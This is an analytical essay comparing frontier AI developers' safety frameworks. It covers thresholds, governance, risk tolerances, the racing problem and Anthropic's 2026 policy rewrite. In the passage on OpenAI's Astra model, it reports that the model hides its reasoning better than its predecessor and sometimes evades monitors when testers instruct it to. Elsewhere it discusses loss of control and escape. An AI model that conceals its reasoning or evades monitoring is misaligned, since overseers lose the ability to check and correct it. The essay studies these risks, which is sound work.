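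An outsider reading Google DeepMind's framework cannot tell who would have the power to stop a release. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, says that the latest update improved the framework overall but that its new governance section is thin. As a division of a very large company, Google DeepMind may well have a clear chain of command that it prefers not to publish. Still, it is harder for outsiders to check a rule when they don't know whose job it is to apply it.

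### What a threshold sets off

At its Critical threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. The 2025 text adds a promise to halt further development until OpenAI has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below the real one, so that staff have time to prepare before a later version of the model reaches the real one. Once a model reaches the real threshold, the company's assessment must also include a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. For misuse risks, safeguards on how people use the model are compulsory only for release outside the company. Google's own staff can keep developing and using the model if its weights are secure enough. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the rule also covers high-risk use inside the company.

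Since Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, crossing a threshold mostly commits the company to adopt particular protections and publish an argument about the risk. The company promises to delay a model only in certain competitive situations.

Because of these differences, one company may call an ability dangerous before another does. For example, companies set different thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical requires a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If AI tripled the pace of progress, a model would cross Anthropic's threshold but might not meet OpenAI's definition. Google DeepMind's first threshold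 of this kind is a "substantial" acceleration, with no figure given.

OpenAI reached its upper threshold for the first time on 7 August 2026, when it decided that Astra, a model then in development, might have Critical hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and imposed its strictest security rules on work involving the model.

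Further tests confirmed the suspicion. One public test was no longer much use because Astra scored 100% on it and may have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI built a new one from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while working on the new test.

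OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised hacking requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at hiding its reasoning and can sometimes get past the monitors when testers tell it to try.

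It is hard to say how much of this caution came from the framework. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, but it says the pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, and a company with no framework might have done the same. The extra monitoring of 7 August and the restricted release are better evidence of the framework's influence, because OpenAI ties both directly to the possible Critical finding.

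### Evidence, speed and cost

The Astra case also illustrates the argument from expertise. OpenAI could study versions of the model without their normal safeguards, watch what happened inside the model as it worked, and hold back training runs that few people outside the company would have known to ask about. A regulator could demand access to all of this, but would need staff who knew what to ask for and could interpret the answers.

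Google DeepMind makes a narrower version of the argument, and it seems right. It says that outsiders who want to misuse a model may try much harder than the developer did to draw out a dangerous ability, so tests for misuse should err on the side of caution. But it does not expect anyone to try harder than a frontier developer to use models for AI research, which would make Google's records of its own progress some of the best evidence available.

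Defenders also say that a company can rewrite its rules about as fast as the models change. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. They now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework in under two years, and Anthropic published more. By comparison, the EU's computing threshold appears not to have changed since the Act was passed, although many observers think it is outdated.

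A company that can change its rules quickly may still not do so in time. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to revise its framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after deciding that Astra might have reached Critical, it was still planning the revision. Critics also worry about how easily companies can change their rules. Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to agree to version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month in which it activated ASL-3.

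A threshold based on a model's abilities spares small models from burdensome safeguards, and does so more precisely than a threshold based on computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, and it has warned users that Astra's safety checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity work. Applying such safeguards to every small model that translates menus or sorts email would be wasteful.

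This argument holds as long as developers can tell which models are below the threshold, which is getting harder at the frontier. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the model of that name, Zvi notes that Google's assessment could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. If that becomes the normal result, thresholds will still exempt small models but will be much less useful for distinguishing between frontier models.

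### The race to the top

The most ambitious argument is that one careful company can improve the others. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", in which it publishes a policy, rivals feel pressure to match it, and governments eventually turn the shared practice into law. Anthropic also hoped that a written requirement would make its staff treat safeguards as necessary for a launch, and that crossing a threshold would produce evidence that could persuade other companies and governments of the danger. Finally, it hoped governments would be ready to help by the time models needed protections that no company could build alone.

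In February 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of how its framework had worked. It considers the framework a success internally, because the company built increasingly accurate filters to meet ASL-3. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies now use similar filters against biological weapons. California, New York and the EU have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks. Anthropic had also hoped to persuade others, but mostly failed. It could not say for certain that its models had crossed a threshold, so its case was weak, and the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

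Anthropic is assessing its own work here, but its account deserves more trust because it admits two large failures. Readers can check some of the rest against other companies' documents. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that it drew partly on Meta's framework in deciding which dangers to track. In June 2025, a month after Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI set out stronger safeguards as its models approached its High threshold for biology. By May 2026, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the new rules in California and the EU.

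None of this proves that Anthropic caused the change. METR had proposed the idea before any company adopted it, and the governments at Seoul asked sixteen companies for frameworks at once. OpenAI might have strengthened its biology safeguards that June whatever Anthropic did, because its models were improving too. I would not put much weight on the filters as proof of the internal effect either, because a company that feared the publicity of a biological attack had reasons to build them without any policy.

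One company can show the others that a safeguard is commercially viable. Before ASL-3, a rival could say that filters good enough to stop weapons advice would ruin the product or cost too much. That excuse became much weaker once Anthropic was running such filters on a commercial model. The same reasoning suggests that the race to the top will stall at measures one company can't afford alone, and Anthropic doubts that one company could afford the protections needed for much more capable models.

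### When the developer is also the judge

The obvious objection to these frameworks is that the developer writes the rules, decides whether it has met them, and can change them when they become inconvenient. Kumari found in November 2026 that much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models (*As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). A company with billions of dollars at stake in a release has a strong incentive to interpret ambiguous results in its own favor.

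Defenders reply that a published rule constrains a company even if the company wrote it. Journalists, rivals and the company's own staff can compare what the company did with what it said it would do. Staff may be the most important because they see what happens inside it.

Anthropic now promises to show the full text of each Risk Report to at least 200 employees, to accept anonymous reports of violations, and not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. It must also publish every change to its safety policy. Its decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards is some evidence that a company can resolve an ambiguous result against its own short-term interest.

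Developers have also begun to let outsiders examine their work. Anthropic's policy provides for reviewers who have no financial interest in the company, see a nearly complete Risk Report and publish their criticism. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that give them access to materials including unfinished models, source code and training data. METR, for instance, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

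These checks are real but leave a lot to the developer. Anthropic must hold a full outside review only when a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information, although the Trust can ask for one at other times. The yearly outside check covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were good. OpenAI's 2025 framework provides for outside testing when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. Its newer agreements go further, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links them to political pressure after the summer's break-ins. OpenAI says they also support its commitments under an accord with the White House. The agreements are therefore weaker evidence of what companies will do without outside pressure.

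The best answer to the objection is probably that developers are meant to judge themselves only temporarily. Anthropic says third parties should ultimately decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. It wants this to apply to every relevant frontier developer, and would accept voluntary review by auditors or standards bodies in the meantime. On this view, companies should write and follow their own rules now because there might otherwise be none for several more generations of models.

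## The case that frameworks fall short of risk management in other dangerous industries

In the United States, aircraft makers analyse the safety of their own planes, much as AI developers test their own models, but the Federal Aviation Administration decides how safe a plane has to be. Under its standard, failures that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. AI developers decide for themselves what test result is good enough, usually without saying what it is.

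*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers could copy the risk management methods of older industries. Much of the criticism in this section is based on this paper. Most of the people who wrote it work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how developers manage risk.

### What the older industries do

The one-in-a-billion figure is a risk tolerance, the most risk that someone will accept, stated as likelihood and severity of harm. Nuclear regulators set tolerances too. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that, for people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer from the plant at most 0.1% of their cancer risk from all other causes. In Britain, a yearly risk of death from a nuclear plant is unacceptable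 above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million, according to Ziosi and colleagues' paper on open problems.

Engineers can't run a reactor for a million years to see whether it meets such a limit, so they calculate the risk from a model of how an accident would happen. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, which either works or fails. A fault tree starts with a failure and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

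Suppose, using invented figures, that a cooling pipe bursts once in a hundred years and each of two backup pumps fails one time in a hundred. If the pumps fail independently, the core overheats once in a million years. But if a fault tree shows that both pumps share a power supply that fails one time in a thousand, the estimated risk is about eleven times as high. Much of the value of building a fault tree comes from finding shared dependencies like this one.

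Engineers then need limits that are easier to check than cancer deaths. For reactors, one such limit is the yearly chance of an accident that damages the core. In 1998, advisers to the commission recommended making this a fundamental goal, with a figure of 1 in 10,000, according to the NRC (2000). The operating limits in each plant's licence are more practical still. NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk* explains that they cover things like procedures and regular equipment tests. Operators are bound by the licence rather than by the 1986 goals, which were only a policy statement.

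Finance is a better model for who should check whom. Campos and colleagues recommend that a named senior manager own each risk and decide how much of it to take. A chief risk officer would challenge those decisions but make none of them, because a person with a launch date to meet is badly placed to judge whether the launch is safe. A board committee would oversee the managers. Internal auditors would check that the system works and report to the board, so that the managers they audit could not easily silence them. Listed companies in the United States must also hire outside auditors for their accounts. These checks do not guarantee safety, since Lehman Brothers collapsed despite having outside auditors and a board committee on risk.

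### Indicators for risk and for safeguards

To apply these methods to AI, Campos and colleagues use two kinds of measurement. Key risk indicators are proxies for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. They can also track conditions outside the company, such as how many criminals use AI, because an increase raises the risk even if the model has not changed. Key control indicators are proxies for how well the safeguards work, such as the share of attacks that a filter stops.

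Risk and control indicators have paired thresholds, so if a risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, the developer must protect it to a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. This risk tolerance and the two thresholds depend on one another, so setting any two determines the third.

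A capability threshold in a developer's framework is a threshold for a risk indicator. Critics usually complain that the developer sets no risk tolerance to go with it and gives no figure for how well the safeguards must work.

### A worked example

All the figures here are invented. A developer decides that its model may add at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack. It estimates that ten people a year will try to carry one out. Without the model, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. With the model and no safeguards, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The added risk per year is then

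*10 × (0.001 − 0.00001) = 0.0099*

or about 1%, which is ten times the tolerance. If safeguards stop a share *s* of the attempts to get help from the model, and the people they stop are no better off than before, the added risk falls to *(1 − s) × 0.0099*. For that to be no more than 0.001, *s* must be about 90%.

The developer now has a target for its filters and can test whether they meet it by hiring people to attack them. The target covers all of an attacker's tries combined, so if each attacker makes ten independent tries, the filters must stop about 99% of tries to defeat 90% of attackers.

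The answer also depends heavily on the estimates behind it.

| Change to the example | Added risk per year without safeguards | Share of attempts that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0099 | 90% |
| 100 would-be attackers a year | 0.099 | 99% |
| The model raises each attacker's chance to only 1 in 10,000 | 0.0009 | none |
| The tolerance is 1 in 10,000 | 0.0099 | 99% |
| The developer keeps half the tolerance in reserve | 0.0099 | 95% |

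The reserve in the last row is a safety margin, which developers often leave out. Ziosi and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one because a model may become more capable after testing, testers may miss some of its capabilities, and attackers may get around the safeguards.

Without a risk tolerance, the developer can still report that its filters stop 80% of attempts, but it cannot say whether that is enough. In the example, an 80% filter leaves an added risk of about 1 in 500 a year, and a 99% filter leaves about 1 in 10,000. A developer that promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as OpenAI does, could release the model in either case without breaking that promise.

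Developers would also struggle to tell when a better model needs stronger safeguards. Suppose the next version doubles each attacker's chance of success to 1 in 500. The filters must now stop 95% of attempts, so last year's 90% filter is no longer good enough. Without a tolerance to compare it with, developers would see only that the filter still stops 90% of attempts.

Campos and colleagues compare a risk tolerance to a budget. A developer that wants a model to be very good at programming might allocate more of the budget to the risk of cyberattacks, leaving less for other dangers. If the developer doesn't add the dangers together, each can seem acceptable on its own. Ziosi and colleagues found that the rules for adding them together are often missing from frameworks or only implied.

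### How close the frameworks come

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., October 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international risk management standards. Under the standards, an organisation should define its limits by likelihood and consequences, and explain its choice. The five developers mostly define theirs by what a model can do, and rarely explain why they set a threshold where they did. It is also unclear whether thresholds at the same level for biology and for AI research represent the same amount of risk. Anthropic was among the most open about its reasons, saying it had loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories.

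The most detailed comparison is SaferAI's. Stelling and colleagues turned the ideas of Campos and colleagues into 65 weighted criteria and scored all twelve published frameworks on each. Scores range from 0% if a criterion is not addressed, through 25% if it is partly covered with few details, to 100% if it is fulfilled in an exemplary way. Vague promises such as "we may consider" score lower than firm ones such as "we will". One researcher scored governance, another scored everything else, and two more reviewed all the results.

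The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers finding dangers, including ones nobody has listed. Risk analysis covers risk tolerance and indicators. Treatment covers safeguards and checks that they still work, and governance covers who decides and who checks.

| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
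| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
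| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best of every peer | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median (last row). Some of these practices come from companies that few people would think of as leaders. G42 is the only one with a proper risk committee of senior managers, and Amazon describes its security in the most detail. But companies with less capable models may find it easier to make promises, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

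The developers scored lowest on some of the most basic practices. Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for unknown dangers, and the other three scored no more than 10%. OpenAI promised a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk in the 2023 version of its framework, but the later version doesn't include that promise.

None of the twelve scored as much as 25% on risk tolerance. Several specify a severity of harm, but no developer states the maximum probability it would accept. xAI, for instance, specifies more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but not how likely such an event is allowed to be. No developer sets a numerical target for its safeguards against misuse either, such as letting fewer than 1% of attacks through.

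Safeguards against loss of control had a median score of 6%. Developers mostly describe research they hope to do. This may reflect the state of the science, since Campos and colleagues knew of no method, as of early 2025, that could give strong assurance that a dangerous language model would behave safely.

The scores for independent checks are harder to excuse. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit. Eight scored zero on having a senior risk officer, and only Anthropic scored more than 25%. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is meant to make decisions or challenge them. Under Anthropic's current policy, the officer helps make them, an arrangement that a separate chief risk officer is supposed to prevent. All twelve developers scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside testers report.

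Some frameworks also became vaguer during the study. Google DeepMind had given AI progress at twice its 2020–2024 pace as an example of a dangerous acceleration, then removed the figure. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places. The companies may have reconsidered what was realistic, but neither explained its edits clearly. If companies stated how much risk they would tolerate, readers could more easily tell whether such edits meant accepting more risk or only measuring it differently.

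### What the scores can and cannot tell us

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote rather than how they behaved, so scores would be low for a careful company that writes little down and high for one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. They also scored whether a commitment was present, without judging its quality. A developer could earn marks for a precise capability threshold that is far too high, or for hiring an auditor who knows nothing about AI.

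The rankings also depend on what is measured. Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind for its framework, but lower in the AI Safety Index, which looks at much more than the frameworks. The scores are also partly out of date, since Anthropic's 34% is for the policy it replaced in February 2026.

SaferAI is scoring developers against its own idea of good practice, and Campos, Papadatos and Murray worked on both the paper and the study. Someone who thinks AI needs a different kind of risk management would have little reason to care about a low score. The study also did not score a reactor operator or an aircraft maker on the same criteria, so it cannot show how far AI companies are behind them. Still, the individual findings do not depend on the percentages. Anyone can search the twelve frameworks for a tolerance that gives both a severity and a probability.

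### Dangers that nobody has thought of

A harsher critique, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, came out in April 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its warnings about advanced AI. It reviews the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had at the time. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who wrote it for themselves rather than for the institute, compare frontier development to walking through a minefield. They say developers try to avoid the mines they can detect and do some work on better detectors, but make almost no allowance for the mines they cannot detect yet.

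Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate four probabilities:

- that they fail to anticipate a dangerous ability
- that their tests miss one
- that they cannot provide adequate safeguards
- that serious harm happens anyway.

None of the five frameworks had a process for producing such estimates. To show how much the developers were assuming, Collman and colleagues quoted them and added the words they thought were missing. For example, where Google DeepMind described safeguards for models that "pose" severe risks, they inserted "we assess to" before "pose".

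The worked example shows how a missed ability can push risk above the developer's tolerance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests fail to show that the model has crossed the threshold, so the developer never turns on its safeguards. That possibility alone contributes 10% of 0.0099, or 0.00099, which is almost the whole tolerance. If the safeguards stop 90% of attempts when the tests do work, the total is about 0.0019, nearly twice the tolerance. A developer that looked only at how well its safeguards work would think it was within its tolerance.

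For dangers already on the list, a developer can deal with part of this problem without numbers. It can assume that a model is dangerous whenever tests are unclear, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, or treat test results as a lower bound, as OpenAI's newer framework does.

Neither precaution helps with dangers that are not on the list. Anthropic had said it did not yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to make commitments about it. Collman and colleagues reply that a developer could reasonably leave out a danger because its risk is below a stated figure, but not because the developer does not understand it. They point to the petroleum industry, where investigators use accidents and near misses to move risks from an "unknown" list to a "known" one. Managers must either plan for each known risk or formally accept it.

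Collman and colleagues also suspect that developers avoid giving probabilities because honest estimates would frighten investors and politicians. They may be right, but they have no direct evidence, and a company that had no idea what the probabilities were would also leave them out. They believe that superintelligence built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, and would want developers to stop even if the frameworks were much better. Their complaint about missing probabilities does not depend on that belief.

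### A young field

Collman and colleagues concede that other industries took decades to learn these practices. Cars, for example, had been in mass production for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. But they doubt that society can bear the harm of learning from AI disasters in the same way, since a car crash kills a limited number of people.

Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a new field. Their results suggest that this explains the low scores in risk analysis better than those in governance. In risk analysis, the best practices of all twelve developers combined would score only 39%, as one would expect if nobody yet knew how to do it well. In governance they would score 75%, but the median score is 20%. Developers could improve their governance without a better science of AI, for example by running internal audits, as banks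 have long known how to do, or by hiring a risk officer who has no say in the launch date.

The older standards are not ready for AI either. Ziosi and colleagues found them abstract, and the main international body reviews its standards only every five years. Frameworks are ahead of the standards in some ways. Some developers use a quick early test to decide when a model needs a deeper one, and some have outsiders attack their safeguards, which the standards rarely mention. A developer that replaced its framework with the standards would lose some of the framework's better ideas.

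### False precision

The more serious reply builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's point that nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so any figure may be little more than a guess. Aviation has good records of how often parts fail, but Ziosi and colleagues say that a lack of historical data makes loss of control harder to estimate. They add that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

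Risk estimates can differ widely even in nuclear power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, compared plants with virtually identical designs, including Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri. According to the plants' own figures, some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway. If engineers can disagree by that much about virtually identical reactors, AI developers will surely do worse. In the worked example, an error of that size in the estimated number of attackers would determine whether the model needed excellent filters or none.

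It also means that a developer could choose its estimates to get the answer it wants. By assuming one attacker a year instead of ten, it could bring the added risk down to 0.00099 and release the model with no safeguards. But a critic could ask why the developer had assumed only one. The group could compare Wolf Creek with Callaway because it had figures for both plants. Vague assurances would have hidden the problem.

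The objection is also much stronger against estimates than against tolerances. A developer needs evidence to estimate a risk, but to state a tolerance it only has to decide how much risk it is willing to impose on other people. It makes that decision every time it releases a model, whether or not it records it. Campos and colleagues think that regulators should set tolerances through a democratic process, as they do in aviation, and that until then developers should at least publish their own. Where harm is hard to quantify, they would accept a tolerance stated as a scenario with a probability, such as a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

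Estimates can improve too. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that breaks an attack into steps, estimates each step with and without AI, and combines the results. Researchers have already applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that safeguards keep risk within a tolerance. But even a range as wide as 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would be useful, because the developer would learn that it does not know whether the risk is within a limit of 1 in 1,000.

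Under the rules that Campos and colleagues suggest, a developer that cannot get its safeguards to the required level must pause development. This is the hardest part of the proposal. Strong assurance against loss of control did not exist when they wrote, so a strict risk tolerance could mean stopping work on the most capable models until someone found a way to provide it, while rivals with looser limits or none carried on.

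## The case that no developer can hold back alone

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and several other developers called for AI to advance more slowly, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Any of them could have started with their own company. They mostly blame a collective action problem for not having gone further. Everyone would be better off if all the developers held back, they argue, but a company that holds back alone puts itself at a disadvantage while its rivals go on as before.

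### Two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, are equally advanced, and each can either slow down to work on safeguards or carry on. In the table, the first number is how good the outcome is for A and the second is how good it is for B. The numbers are invented and cover everything a company cares about, including its profits and its fear of a disaster.

| | B slows down | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
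| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A carries on | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies prefer slowing down together (3 each) to carrying on together (1 each). But whatever B does, A gains a point by carrying on, and the same is true for B, so both carry on and get 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement to slow down would not last without penalties for breaking it.

Now suppose both companies fear the technology more, so that getting ahead while the other slows down is worth only 2 instead of 4. If A thinks there is a chance *p* that B will slow down, slowing down is worth *3p* to A on average and carrying on is worth *2p + (1 − p)*, or *1 + p*. A should therefore slow down whenever *p* is above one half. In this version, known as an assurance game, the companies need good information about each other more than they need penalties.

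OpenAI's leaders describe their situation in roughly the second way. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, is more pessimistic. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If such a company would also rather race than slow down together, better information will not help.

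### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's policy used to run against this logic, at least on paper, by committing the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. METR's December 2025 comparison, which lists Anthropic as having conditions for halting both release and development, describes the older text.

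*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, compares the old and new versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. Protecting model weights against theft by states, which the old policy had reserved for more capable models, is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic will adopt such measures if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard it already had.

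To make up for the lost promise, Anthropic added two kinds of document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals that the company calls "ambitious but achievable". In Risk Reports, the company assesses the danger from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explains why it went ahead with them.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was the collective action problem. It argued that if it stopped to build safeguards and others did not, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. One weakness in this argument is that a company is more careful than its rivals only while it does things they don't, so society gains less from having it in the lead the more it matches their pace.

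Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, adds that people inside the company read its old policy as requiring defences against state-backed attackers once models reached the next levels of ability. Its leaders thought models might well reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the defences ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. He expected that pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist in Washington and help its rivals raise money and hire.

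He also thinks the old policy made it harder to be honest about risk. If a company must stop once it finds that a model has reached a threshold, the people who assess the model are under pressure to find that it hasn't. Suppose the tests leave a 40% chance that a model has reached the threshold. The company can assume that it has if the required response is a few months' work on filters, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, but if the response is a two-year halt, the company will look very hard for reasons to believe that it hasn't. So the more disruptive the required response, the less an outsider should trust a developer's finding that its model is still below the threshold. A Risk Report has no such threshold, although the people who write it still work for a company that wants to release the model.

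The versions of April and July 2026 kept this structure, and the change may already have mattered. In November METR, which Anthropic had invited to study its internal data and interview its staff, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. The estimate ranged widely, from roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast, but METR thought AI's own work probably explained most of the increase. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic appears to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If she is right, then within nine months of the change Anthropic reached one of the levels at which, on Karnofsky's reading, the old policy would have stopped it. Under version 3.0, reaching that level committed Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals on its Roadmap.

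### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics say it did. Some had understood the policy as a promise to stop alone if necessary, and recall Anthropic employees repeatedly telling them so. Others say people made career decisions relying on it. The critics argue that a company hasn't really committed to anything if it can rewrite its commitments whenever they start to hurt it.

Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never a main aim, that the policy always allowed for revision, and that he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He also wishes the original had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment, which concedes much of the complaint. Anthropic had called the policy "a public commitment" and put the exception for reckless competitors in a footnote.

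Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise to pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that each model added little risk. Or it could admit that it would not pause alone and publish more about its reasoning. They think the third option was the best, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause anyway.

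Even so, a promise that outsiders doubt can be useful, because breaking it in public is embarrassing and may bring in regulators. Williams and Freund accept that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable danger would cause less alarm than a pause. They also worry that other companies will copy the looser commitments without copying the new reports. They argue that if only collective action can keep risk low, as Anthropic argues, the company should have campaigned harder for regulation. It could also have promised more on its own with little sacrifice, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before it deploys its most capable models.

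### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Exceptions for reckless competitors date back to the first frameworks. In 2023, METR proposed that developers include an exception in case others rushed ahead. A developer that used it was supposed to tell its staff, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless competitor seemed about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version made this much easier, requiring only that another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to press the American government to act. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model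 without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

These clauses rely on the idea of marginal risk, which often makes sense for misuse. If someone else's model already explains how to make a pathogen, attackers will use that one, so strict filters on a second model will prevent few attacks. The idea works badly for loss of control, because a system that might escape from one company is no less dangerous when another company has built something similar. Together, the two systems create two chances of an escape.

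Judging each model by its marginal risk can also hide a steady rise in total risk. Suppose two developers take turns releasing models, and each accepts a model if it adds no more than 10% to the risk of the last one on the market. After *n* releases, the risk can reach *1.1^n* times the original. That is 61% higher after five releases and about two and a half times as high after ten, yet each company could truthfully report every increase as small. If they had instead agreed never to go more than 25% above the original level, they would have had to refuse the third release, which takes the risk 33% above it.

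OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival could keep companies from repeatedly undercutting each other. If two companies both followed that rule and measured safeguards the same way, the one with weaker safeguards could not lower them further. But the risk could still rise if they released more capable models with the same filters.

### The two essays on pacing

By the summer of 2026 the companies were openly asking for a way to slow down together. In June Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI said that same week that democratic governments should make the rules, rather than companies acting alone. In July staff at several developers signed a letter calling for tools to control the pace of frontier AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier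 Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists Dario Amodei and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, among the signatories.

Amodei followed with two essays. The first, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, appeared on 12 September and proposed three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with the same kind of access as employees. Democratic governments and industry would together control the pace of AI. The United States would seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. The second essay, published on 30 November, outlined legislation and listed what the company had done voluntarily in the meantime.

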